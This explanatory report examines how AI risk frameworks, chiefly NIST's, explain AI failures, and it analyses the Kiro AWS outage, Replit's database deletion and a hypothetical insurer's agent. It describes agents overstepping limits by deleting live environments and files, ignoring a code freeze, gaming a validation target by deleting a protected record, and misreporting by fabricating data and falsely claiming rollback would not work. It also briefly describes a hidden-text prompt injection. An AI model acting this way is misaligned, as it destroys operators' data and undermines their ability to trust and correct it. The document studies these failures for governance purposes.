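# How enterprise AI risk frameworks explain failure, and what their explanations leave out

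## What a risk framework is, and five ways to explain an AI failure

An AI risk framework is a published scheme for finding, ranking and treating the risks of AI. Companies use these frameworks to decide which AI systems to use, who is responsible for them, and what precautions they need. Most frameworks are voluntary. Each is based on some explanation of why AI systems fail, and a company that follows the framework will mostly guard against the failures that explanation covers.

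### How a framework works

The basic procedure predates its use for AI. *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for risks of every kind, describes it as a cycle. An organisation first decides what to assess and how much risk to accept. It then identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its own criteria, treats those that need it, and keeps monitoring and recording the results.

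Consider an insurance company that wants an AI agent to tidy its customer records. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files or running commands, and does not only produce text. The company's risk manager starts by writing down what might go wrong, and one entry reads "agent deletes a customer's file". Next comes the ranking. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST does not fix a formula, but a common simplification is to multiply:

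risk = likelihood × severity

If the manager expects a 10 percent chance per year of losing a file, at a cost of $20,000, the entry scores $2,000. A 50 percent chance of a $1,000 formatting mistake scores $500 and ranks lower. The manager then assigns the entry an owner, perhaps the head of customer service, who chooses controls. A control is any safeguard against a risk, such as a permission limit, a review step or a test. The company then decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. It warns that trying to remove every risk can be counterproductive, but advises halting development and deployment when a system presents unacceptable risk.

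The procedure depends on a theory of failure in at least two places. A risk that nobody has thought of gets no entry, and an estimate of likelihood is partly a guess about causes. The chance that a clerk types the wrong name has little to do with the chance that a criminal tampers with the agent, and a company may have years of records on clerks' errors and none on tampering. NIST acknowledges that poorly understood AI risks are hard to measure, and adds that a missing measurement does not make a risk either high or low. But a busy manager can easily leave an unmeasured risk at the bottom of the list.

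Several kinds of organisation publish frameworks for AI. Governments issue guidance, such as the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST developed over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organisations and is now revising. Standards bodies write requirements that outside auditors can certify organisations against, such as ISO/IEC 42001. AI developers (the companies that build models) and cloud providers publish charts that divide duties between themselves and deployers (the companies that put the models to use). Consultancies offer playbooks, and security groups maintain ranked lists of threats.

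Companies adopt voluntary schemes partly because other people ask about them. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, AI governance increasingly comes up in procurement, customer evaluations and regulatory reviews. Adopters also report benefits. In April and May 2026, Schellman surveyed companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue for *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026). IT Brief New Zealand reported that 57 percent of respondents linked governance work to better internal efficiency, 49 percent to readiness for new regulation and 39 percent to greater customer trust. These are respondents' impressions rather than measurements, and Schellman has an interest in the results because it sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

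### One deleted file, five explanations

Suppose the insurer's agent is deployed, and the file of a customer named Hartley disappears. The agent's log records only the deletion. At least five different accounts could explain it.

A user error explanation attributes a failure to a person who used, instructed or trusted the system wrongly. In this version, the clerk asked the agent to remove "the old Hartley record", forgot that the company insures two Hartleys, and clicked "approve" when the agent asked for confirmation. The company will probably retrain the clerk or rewrite the instructions.

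Misconfiguration is failure attributed to how the system was set up, especially overly broad permissions. The agent only had to read records and mark possible duplicates for a person to review, but the IT department had given its account permission to delete anything in the database. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

An attack requires an outsider who manipulates the system. Someone sent the insurer an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to delete the Hartley file. The agent read the email during its normal work and deleted the file. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish them. A company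 that accepts this explanation will filter incoming text and restrict what the agent may do after reading material from outsiders.

Now suppose that the clerk's request was clear, the permissions were sensible and nobody interfered. The agent compared two records for "J. Hartley" with the same date of birth, classed them as duplicates and deleted one, but the records belonged to twins. This is model error, a wrong output from a model doing its task badly. Invented facts in a written answer are also model errors. Companies respond by measuring accuracy and having people check the results.

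Model misbehaviour is an action that no operator or attacker directed and that crosses limits the model was given or should have inferred. Here the company had told the agent to bring the number of records failing a validation check down to zero, and never to delete the file of a customer with an open claim. Hartley's file kept failing the check, and the agent deleted it despite Hartley's open claim, which brought the count to zero. The definition only compares what the agent did with what people had told it and what they could reasonably expect, so it does not require that a model have intentions in the human sense. The matching control is behaviour testing, which measures how a model itself tends to act, including under pressure or temptation, before and during use.

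Model error and model misbehaviour are both model-originated failures, and they can be hard to tell apart. Deleting the file was an error if the agent misread the claim as closed, but misbehaviour if its own notes listed the claim as open. An investigator can examine the text the agent worked from and any reasoning it wrote down, and run the same task many times with small changes to see when the deletion recurs. The words "should have inferred" also leave room for argument. Perhaps nobody told the agent not to destroy the only copy of a document, though any new employee would know not to.

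Access controls help whichever explanation is true, because they limit what any actor can reach or change. Deleting a record requires the same permission whether the cause is a careless clerk, a hidden instruction or a misbehaving model. This is a good reason to start with access controls without waiting for a diagnosis. However, an agent whose job is to remove duplicates needs permission to delete, and a permission setting cannot distinguish the records of twins from duplicate records. Within the access the job requires, the outcome depends on the model, and a company has little reason to examine the model unless its framework treats it as a possible source of failure.

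### Several causes at once

Real incidents seldom fit a single explanation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a coding agent that was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data in September 2026. Most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a testing environment, the agent mistook the environment's Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores past versions, so badly that the file history was unrecoverable.

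The agent's handling of the junctions was a model error, but developers discussing the case on Reddit criticised the lack of remote backups, which is a complaint about the user. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) identified the tool as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and appeared under the line "A classic case of FAFO", internet slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences. A security engineer could add that the failure was also a misconfiguration, because an agent rebuilding a test environment had no need for write access to live files.

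All of these explanations pass the ordinary test for a cause, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. If the agent had recognised the junctions, it would not have deleted the live files. If its account had lacked write access to them, the mistake would have done no damage. If there had been a remote copy, the owner would have lost only an afternoon. The facts rule out some explanations, since neither report mentions an attacker, but they do not show which of the remaining ones is "the" cause. People usually give that name to the factor they think someone ought to have changed, which is a judgement about duties as much as about events.

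A single article can contain two such judgements. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database. The headline attributes the loss to the AI, which confused the live and test environments. The summary presents it as a lesson for the developer about the consequences of unlimited permissions.

Vendors' statistics also don't show which explanation is right. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits from a large number. Even if the count is accurate, it rules out only attack, and any of the other four explanations could still apply.

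### Older research on who gets the blame

Safety researchers have studied this choice for decades. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues that the assumptions in an accident model shape how accidents are analysed, and therefore what the analysis finds. An early example is Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, which pictured an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. One of them was "fault of the person", so an investigator using the model will tend to find a person at fault.

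Writing about medicine in *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished two approaches to accidents. The person approach traces an accident to a front-line worker's forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, and its remedies are disciplinary measures, retraining and more written procedures. Under the system approach, investigators expect people to make mistakes and ask why the defences failed. Reason acknowledged that blaming individuals is "emotionally more satisfying" and that separating a worker's act from the institution's responsibility suits managers. But he argued that the person approach hides recurring patterns, because the same circumstances lead different people to make similar errors.

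Reason compares a system's layers of defence to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers, builders and managers create and which may lie dormant for years. In the insurer's case, the clerk's careless approval is an active failure and the broad delete permission is a latent condition.

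The analogy with AI needs care in two respects. First, Reason starts from the premise that nobody can change the human condition, so safety has to come from changing the conditions of work. But a developer can retrain an AI model, and a deployer can test it or choose another. A defence that only adds safeguards around the model therefore gives up the option of improving or replacing it. Second, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the picture draws attention to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action. That emphasis fits slips and bad settings much better than it fits attackers, who look for holes in the defences, or agents, which may do the same by trying one route after another until something works.

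*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who work beside automated systems take the blame when something goes wrong. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, which they needed to know.

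Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, bears most directly on frameworks. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. The rules covered the software but not the handover from software to human. As the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, only the pilot could have failed. Elish's argument is limited to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability. Elish also gives a counterexample. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, after months of inquiry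 had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A third strand comes from accounting. Michael Power of the London School of Economics argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. A hospital or university can easily show that it has a procedure and that staff signed the forms, but it is much harder to audit whether patients recovered or students learned anything. Power was interpreting institutions, not measuring an effect, and a procedure that is easy to check may still be useful. But his argument is a reason to keep evidence of compliance separate from evidence of safety.

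### Four questions for any framework

**Which sources of failure does it name?** Broad terms need a close reading. "Unreliable output", for example, covers the agent that confused the twins but not the agent that deleted a file to reach its target.

**Whom does it make responsible?** Many companies have not decided who is responsible when AI fails. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covered people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* reports that 28 percent named the board or executives as ultimately responsible, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer and 13 percent the chief information security officer, while 20 percent did not know. Only 43 percent were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate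 a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. A company that is unsure may well take its explanation from the framework it already uses.

An explanation of failure may lead to a control such as human review, which adds a safeguard but also adds a person who can later be blamed when the system fails.

**What could go wrong in a firm that complied fully?** Suppose the insurer has done everything its framework requires. The deletion risk has an entry and an owner, the agent can delete only the records in its own queue, and a clerk approves each deletion. On a busy afternoon the agent submits 300 deletions. One is for Hartley's record, with "duplicate" entered as the reason. The clerk approves all 300, and a month later an auditor reads the log and finds a signature beside every line.

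## The Kiro outage at Amazon: user error or the tool's own decision

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) feature that shows customers their cloud spending. The outage became news in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's own AI agents had caused it. Amazon replied a day later that the cause was "user error". The newspaper and Amazon agree on many of the facts, so their dispute is largely about which fact to call the cause.

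### The two accounts

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025. A developer describes a task, and Kiro writes code, edits files and runs commands to complete it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times story in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro selected a plan to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. In press reports, "decided" means that the software selected this action without a person specifying it.

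The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It said changes like these normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers could make them without it. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

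Amazon's reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon added that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

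Amazon's phrase combines user error and misconfiguration, but its statements do not identify who configured the role. If the engineer widened the permissions, "user error" fits. But if an administrator created the role months earlier, the engineer may have known no more than anyone else about what it allowed. Calling that a user's error would blame the person nearest to the failure, a pattern Elish observed with operators of other automated systems.

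### What is settled and what is not

Amazon accepts that the interruption happened, that an AI tool was in use and that the engineer's role was too broad, and a spokesperson confirmed the outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters. In its public post, Amazon says the outage affected one of 39 regions worldwide, while in its statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it says the outage affected one of two regions in mainland China. Both can be true, but the second better conveys what the outage meant for customers there.

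The 13-hour figure and the plan to delete the environment come from the newspaper's unnamed sources. In its post, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length, and neither confirms nor denies a deletion. This silence weakly supports the story, because Amazon flatly denies another of the newspaper's claims in the same post. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro carried out the deletion through CloudFormation, AWS's service for building environments from templates. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticises AWS, gives no source for this.

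Amazon wrote an internal review, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never shared it publicly. This is normal for AWS, which publishes roughly one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack. Without the review, outsiders can't see the engineers' instructions to Kiro, the commands it ran or any approvals the engineers gave.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Kiro by subscription, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of staff to use the tool every week. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct press coverage of a routine outage. The newspaper's sources may have had motives too, perhaps including dislike of the 80 percent target.

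The Financial Times reported another recent outage, involving Amazon's coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its public post then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon and not in the AWS business. That would reconcile the two statements, since Amazon would be disputing where the incident happened, not whether it happened. The senior AWS employee had spoken of "at least two production outages", and an AWS statement to The Decoder referred to safeguards added after "these events", but neither detail is enough to show that the spokesperson was wrong.

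### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right that the role would have allowed any person or tool using it to delete the environment. But an ordinary deployment script deletes an environment because somebody wrote a line telling it to, and a colleague can find that line before the script runs. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers asked Kiro for a change and Kiro introduced the deletion, so nobody could have reviewed that step before Kiro proposed it.

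Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget. The case supports Amazon's view that outages don't require AI, and it also shows that the company is willing to name a tool as the cause. Amazon could answer that a bug departs from what the programmers intended, while Kiro worked normally within the access it had. But nobody specifies line by line what an agent should do, so it is difficult to prove that one worked as intended.

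The comparison with manual action is stronger. Cloud engineers often replace a faulty environment instead of repairing it, which is harmless when no live service depends on that environment. An engineer working by hand could have made the same choice, so the comparison depends on how often engineers and AI tools each make bad choices. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements contain no figures.

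Figures comparing outages caused by agents and engineers would have to include how many changes each made and how difficult those changes were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers working by hand make 10,000 changes to live systems and cause 10 outages, while agents make 1,000 changes and cause 2. The agents cause only a sixth of the outages, but their rate of 0.2 percent is twice the engineers' 0.1 percent. Two outages are also too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, and the comparison is unfair if engineers keep the difficult changes for themselves.

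Amazon's remark that AI tools' involvement was a "coincidence" raises the same problem. If most developers use AI every week, AI tools will be running during many outages they did not cause. Coincidence would explain why an agent was open in another window during the outage, but not why an agent issued the deletion.

Amazon also argued that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's documentation is less categorical. *Autopilot*, which AWS updated on 18 December 2025, describes a default mode in which the agent can edit files, run commands and make architectural decisions "without asking for approval at each step". *Privacy and security*, dated August 2026, explains that in the default mode edits to files take effect at once, but commands need the user's approval unless the user has listed them as trusted. According to *Managing tool permissions*, the command-line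 version asks before each call to AWS services unless the user has chosen to trust them.

"Any action" is therefore too broad. But deleting a cloud environment usually takes a command or a call to AWS, so Amazon is probably right about the deletion, if the version its engineers used in December followed the same rules. In that case, somebody either approved the deletion or had turned off approval requests, which Kiro's guidance warns customers never to do entirely in production. This is the best evidence for user error, although a user could have trusted more commands than they realised. Kiro's older trust list checked only the beginning of a command. Someone who trusted every command starting with "npm", a common programming utility, also trusted anything joined on after it, unless a separate list of forbidden text caught it.

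### Removing one cause at a time

The but-for test is more useful when an investigator removes each factor in turn and also asks what danger would remain. The table does this for the Kiro outage, assuming the newspaper's account is correct.

| Factor removed | What happens in December | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The role's excess permission | AWS refuses the deletion, and Cost Explorer keeps running | An agent that may choose deletion again wherever its role allows it |
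| The agent's choice to delete | Kiro attempts a smaller repair | A role that a careless engineer, a faulty script or an intruder could use to delete the environment |
| The freedom to act without a second approval | A colleague may stop the plan, if it is clear and the colleague knows what depends on the environment | The broad role and the agent's tendency |
| The engineers' decision to let Kiro work unattended | An engineer may notice the plan in time | The same two dangers, held back by one person's attention |

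The permission made the deletion possible, and the agent's choice to delete led to the outage. If either had been missing, Cost Explorer would probably have kept running. Amazon's argument about other tools shows that the permission was necessary, but "not AI" also requires that the agent's choice made no difference. A headline that blames only the AI makes the opposite mistake, because the same choice under a narrower role would have produced at most an error message.

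Starting with the role makes practical sense because an administrator can correct it quickly and verify the correction. A model's tendencies are harder to change, and the next version may behave differently. But narrowing the role has the same limit here as in the insurer's database, since an agent whose job is to rebuild environments needs permission to delete them.

The public record has too little detail to classify Kiro's choice. It was a model error if Kiro mistook a live environment for a disposable one or badly underestimated how long rebuilding would take. It was model misbehaviour if Kiro deleted the environment when the engineers had told it to keep the service running, or when it should have inferred this. If an engineer read and approved the plan, an operator directed the action, so it was not misbehaviour, though the plan may still have been poor.

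### From explanation to remedy

After the outage, Amazon trained staff and began requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder thought these measures did not fit well with the claim of user error, since Amazon introduced them only afterwards. But they conflict with that claim less than they seem to, because organisations often respond to one person's mistake by adding a check for everyone, as Reason's system approach recommends. The new rule still suggests that the problem lay in Amazon's procedures as well as in one engineer's conduct.

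Peer review is a natural remedy if the problem was loose access, but how well it would restrain an agent depends on details that Amazon's post leaves out. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If reviewers only approve an engineer's request to work on a live system, they may never see what the agent does an hour later. Reviewing each command could stop a deletion, but reviewers would also have to read many harmless commands.

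To diagnose model misbehaviour, or even model error, Amazon would have needed to test Kiro itself. Its engineers could build a copy of the environment, give Kiro the same task a few hundred times, and count how often it deletes something. They could then label the environment as one that customers depend on in some runs, and make the smaller repair slow or have it fail at first in others. In a third set of runs, Kiro's role could lack permission for the deletion, so that the engineers could see whether Kiro stops or looks for another way. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends this general approach, with realistic tests before deployment and simulated outages to find out how far the damage could spread.

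Such tests have a statistical limit. If an agent makes no deletions in *n* independent runs, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

maximum rate ≈ 3 / *n*

Three hundred test runs without a deletion rule out a deletion rate much above 1 percent. A company that gives its agents 5,000 similar tasks a year could still see up to 50 deletions. Testing would show Amazon whether the choice to delete was rare or common, but Amazon would still need to give its agents narrow roles.

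The same diagnosis might lead to changes in the product. Kiro could ask for confirmation before any deletion, whatever the user had chosen to trust, or could work under its own narrower role instead of the engineer's. AWS has since rebuilt part of the permission system, though it does not present the change as a response to the outage. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes rules, introduced with version 1.0, that deny an action, allow it or make the agent ask first. A denial overrides the other rules, and a company's administrators can impose one on all users. These rules limit what Kiro can do but don't change what it tends to choose. Amazon mentioned "numerous safeguards" and named only some, so it may have tested Kiro privately.

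Amazon gave a similar explanation a few weeks later, after several outages on its retail website in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. The reason for the deletion is not public, but it may have protected the tools' reputation or corrected a mistake. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Bad advice from a model is a model error, even when the advice comes from an old document and a person acts on it. Amazon's stated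 remedy was to update its internal guidance, and it denied reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

### Replit's answer to a similar failure

Five months before the Kiro outage, the software company Replit responded very differently to a deletion. Replit sells an agent that builds applications from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it in July 2025 when it deleted his project's live database.

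Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes. SaaStr reported eleven warnings in capital letters. When database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on live business data. It could do this because the development version and the live application shared a database. SaaStr wondered whether that was its own fault, and said it had never imagined the two would share one.

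*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, also refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Accounts of the events come largely from Lemkin, an unhappy customer at the time. Even so, the case for model misbehaviour is much stronger here than in the Kiro outage, because the agent acted against an explicit instruction. TechTarget also quotes the agent's written confession to a "catastrophic error in judgment", but this adds little evidence because a language model can generate such a confession whatever the cause of a failure.

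Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not blame the customer. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, and began work on a planning-only mode for discussing changes without risking code. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. heise online reported that all users would get the database separation automatically within weeks. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published application uses another.

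Amazon announced a change to a procedure for its own staff, while Replit announced a change to its product for all customers. This is partly because Replit's user was a paying customer with a large audience and Replit had designed the shared database itself, whereas Kiro does not decide which roles AWS engineers hold.

Although Replit admitted that its agent was at fault, it responded mostly with access controls. Separate databases limit the damage to test data when an agent ignores a freeze, but they don't stop it from ignoring one. Planning-only mode enforces the freeze without relying on the agent to comply. The only remedy aimed at the agent itself addressed its knowledge. Masad said it had lacked access to the proper internal documentation and promised to fix that.

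Better documentation might have prevented another failure. The agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work in this situation, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. A separate database would have protected the live data, but it would not have stopped the agent from giving him false information about how to recover it.

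## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

Replit's agent deleted live data during a code freeze and gave its user false information about how to get the data back. NIST's generative AI profile has an entry for false information but none for an agent that violates a limit it was given.

NIST published a general framework for all kinds of AI in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. A profile is a version of the framework fitted to one technology or setting.

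### Four functions and seven traits

Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, though some laws now refer to it. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, staff training, inventory of AI systems and who answers for which risk. Map covers one system in its context, including its purpose, its users and what might go wrong, and leads to an initial decision about whether to proceed. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers choosing which risks to treat, treating them and preparing for incidents.

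At the insurance company, Govern would include making the head of customer service responsible for the record-tidying agent. Under Map, the team would note that the agent reads and deletes customer files and could delete the wrong one. Under Measure, the team would run the agent on a copy of the database and count the mistakes. Under Manage, it would add an approval step, keep backups and decide when to switch the agent off.

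The framework divides its functions into 72 more specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems. Companies may choose among them, and NIST says they are not a checklist. In 2023, NIST had not evaluated whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it left that to future work.

Under Measure, organizations test AI systems for seven traits of trustworthiness: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other traits. It also expects trade-offs, for example when a technique that protects privacy makes a system less accurate.

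The traits describe how a system performs but don't explain why it fails. A reliable system can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. By this definition, the insurer's agent was unreliable when it deleted Hartley's file to reach its target, because it broke the company's rule about open claims. If nobody had written that rule down, a tester who compared the agent with its requirements might have found nothing wrong. Safety is broader because a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", but testers can only check the conditions somebody has thought of.

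NIST also calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that social dynamics and human behaviour influence them. On this view, risk can arise from the technology combined with how people use it, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the society around it. That describes the Kiro outage better than "user error" does. A team working through Map could list the engineer's broad role, the missing second approval and the tool's deletion of the environment without having to name one of them as the cause. But a long list of contributing factors doesn't show the team which to test.

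The 2023 framework can cover model misbehaviour, though it doesn't name it. NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down systems that deviate from "intended or expected functionality". One outcome under the Manage function is a mechanism for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. According to an appendix, the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict than those of ordinary software. These provisions apply whatever made a system deviate, but they mostly help after somebody has noticed the deviation. At the insurer, that might not happen until Hartley telephones about the claim.

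### Which systems come first, and when to stop

No organisation can treat every risk at once, so section 1.2.3 of the framework gives advice on which to prioritise. NIST suggests that systems may deserve more attention at the start if they deal directly with people or if their training data include personal information. It adds that systems designed to interact only with other computer systems, and trained on non-sensitive data, "may call for lower initial prioritization".

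This is reasonable for the kind of system the passage seems to describe. Its example of non-sensitive data is data collected from the physical environment, which suggests something like a program that adjusts a cooling system from temperature readings. Strictly, the passage doesn't cover a coding agent such as Kiro, which takes instructions from engineers and runs on a language model whose training text probably included personal information. But a manager could easily put an agent that works on servers and files in the low-priority group, even though it can damage them in ways a customer service chatbot cannot. NIST partly guards against this reading by saying that systems without human contact still need regular assessment, because they can have downstream effects on safety or society.

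NIST advises that when a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risk. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks. Each organisation still decides what counts as unacceptable.

A company can stop a system without knowing why it failed, but it needs an explanation of the failure before it can responsibly restart it. Suppose the insurer switches off its agent after the Hartley deletion, concludes that the permissions were too broad, narrows them, and switches the agent back on. If the real cause was the agent's pursuit of its target, the agent may now delete another inconvenient file that it can still reach.

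### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a separate document numbered NIST AI 600-1, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The table matches each risk to the closest of the five explanations of failure.

Some of the risks involve deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a working system to harm someone else. Such misuse counts as an attack if the person manipulates the system to get past its limits (jailbreaking). Otherwise it falls outside the five explanations, because the system did what its user wanted.

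| Risk | What can go wrong | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | People get easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Deliberate misuse or attack |
| Confabulation | The system states falsehoods with confidence | Model error |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | The system produces threats or incitement, or recommends self-harm | Deliberate misuse, attack or model error |
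| Data privacy | The system leaks personal data or infers sensitive facts about someone | Attack or model error |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses energy and causes emissions | None, because this happens when everything works |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Some groups get worse results, or outputs become too alike | Model error |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust the system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it | User error, with a mention of misconfiguration |
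| Information integrity | False content spreads, by accident or by design | Model error or deliberate misuse |
| Information security | Criminals use AI for hacking, or attack the AI itself | Deliberate misuse or attack |
| Intellectual property | The system reproduces protected works or exposes trade secrets | Model error or deliberate misuse |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People create sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults | Deliberate misuse |
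| Value chain and component integration | Outside suppliers' data, models or software turn out to be unsuitable | Misconfiguration, in a loose sense |

Model error is a possible explanation in six of the twelve rows, and model misbehaviour in none. Another reader might sort some rows differently, but would struggle to find one whose definition describes a system that breaks its operator's rules, knowingly or not, to finish a task.

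In the profile, NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from statistical patterns in its training data, and a likely continuation may be false. A model can also invent reasoning or a citation to support its answer. So a doctor might make a wrong diagnosis because a generated summary of the patient's records contains an invented detail. By this explanation, such errors can happen even when no one has used the system carelessly.

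The profile comes closest to discussing deception in the same section, where NIST notes that a language model could falsely claim to be human and describes how far models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. Treating such cases as confabulation can hide the difference between getting facts wrong and concealing a failure. According to the incident report about Replit, the agent made up data to cover its mistake. A company could log this as false content and respond by testing factual accuracy, but an agent might pass that test and still conceal a failed task.

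### "Human behavior" as the source

In its introduction to the twelve risks, NIST says that some come from a model's design, training or operation. It says many "originate from human behavior", including abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing, whether or not the person is hostile. Others result from interactions between a person and a system.

The claim that risks begin with people is plainly right for forged videos or weapons research, but it describes the kinds of risk on a list and isn't based on a count of incidents. A list with separate entries for weapons, abusive images and disinformation will contain many risks that begin with people. That doesn't mean most of the failures a company will see from its own agents begin the same way.

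Footnote 5 of the profile offers a grouping of the risks that NIST based partly on an international scientific report on AI safety published by the UK. Confabulation goes under "Technical / Model risks (or risk from malfunction)", with harmful bias and dangerous recommendations. Human-AI configuration goes under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", with weapons information and abusive images. The second group therefore includes both a clerk's excessive trust in an AI agent and a deliberate attempt to make a chemical weapon.

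The footnote shouldn't be given too much weight, because NIST presents the grouping as one possibility among others and notes that some risks cut across it. Data privacy appears in all three groups, including the one for effects on society and the environment. Still, over-reliance depends partly on how a system presents itself, and a heading about human misuse leaves that out. Elish found the same tendency in accounts of accidents.

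Section 2.7 describes human-AI configuration in full and is fairer to users. NIST explains that people may over-rely on generative AI because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable. It calls this excessive deference to automated systems automation bias, and says it can worsen other risks, including confabulation. Experts can also reject a system that would have helped them.

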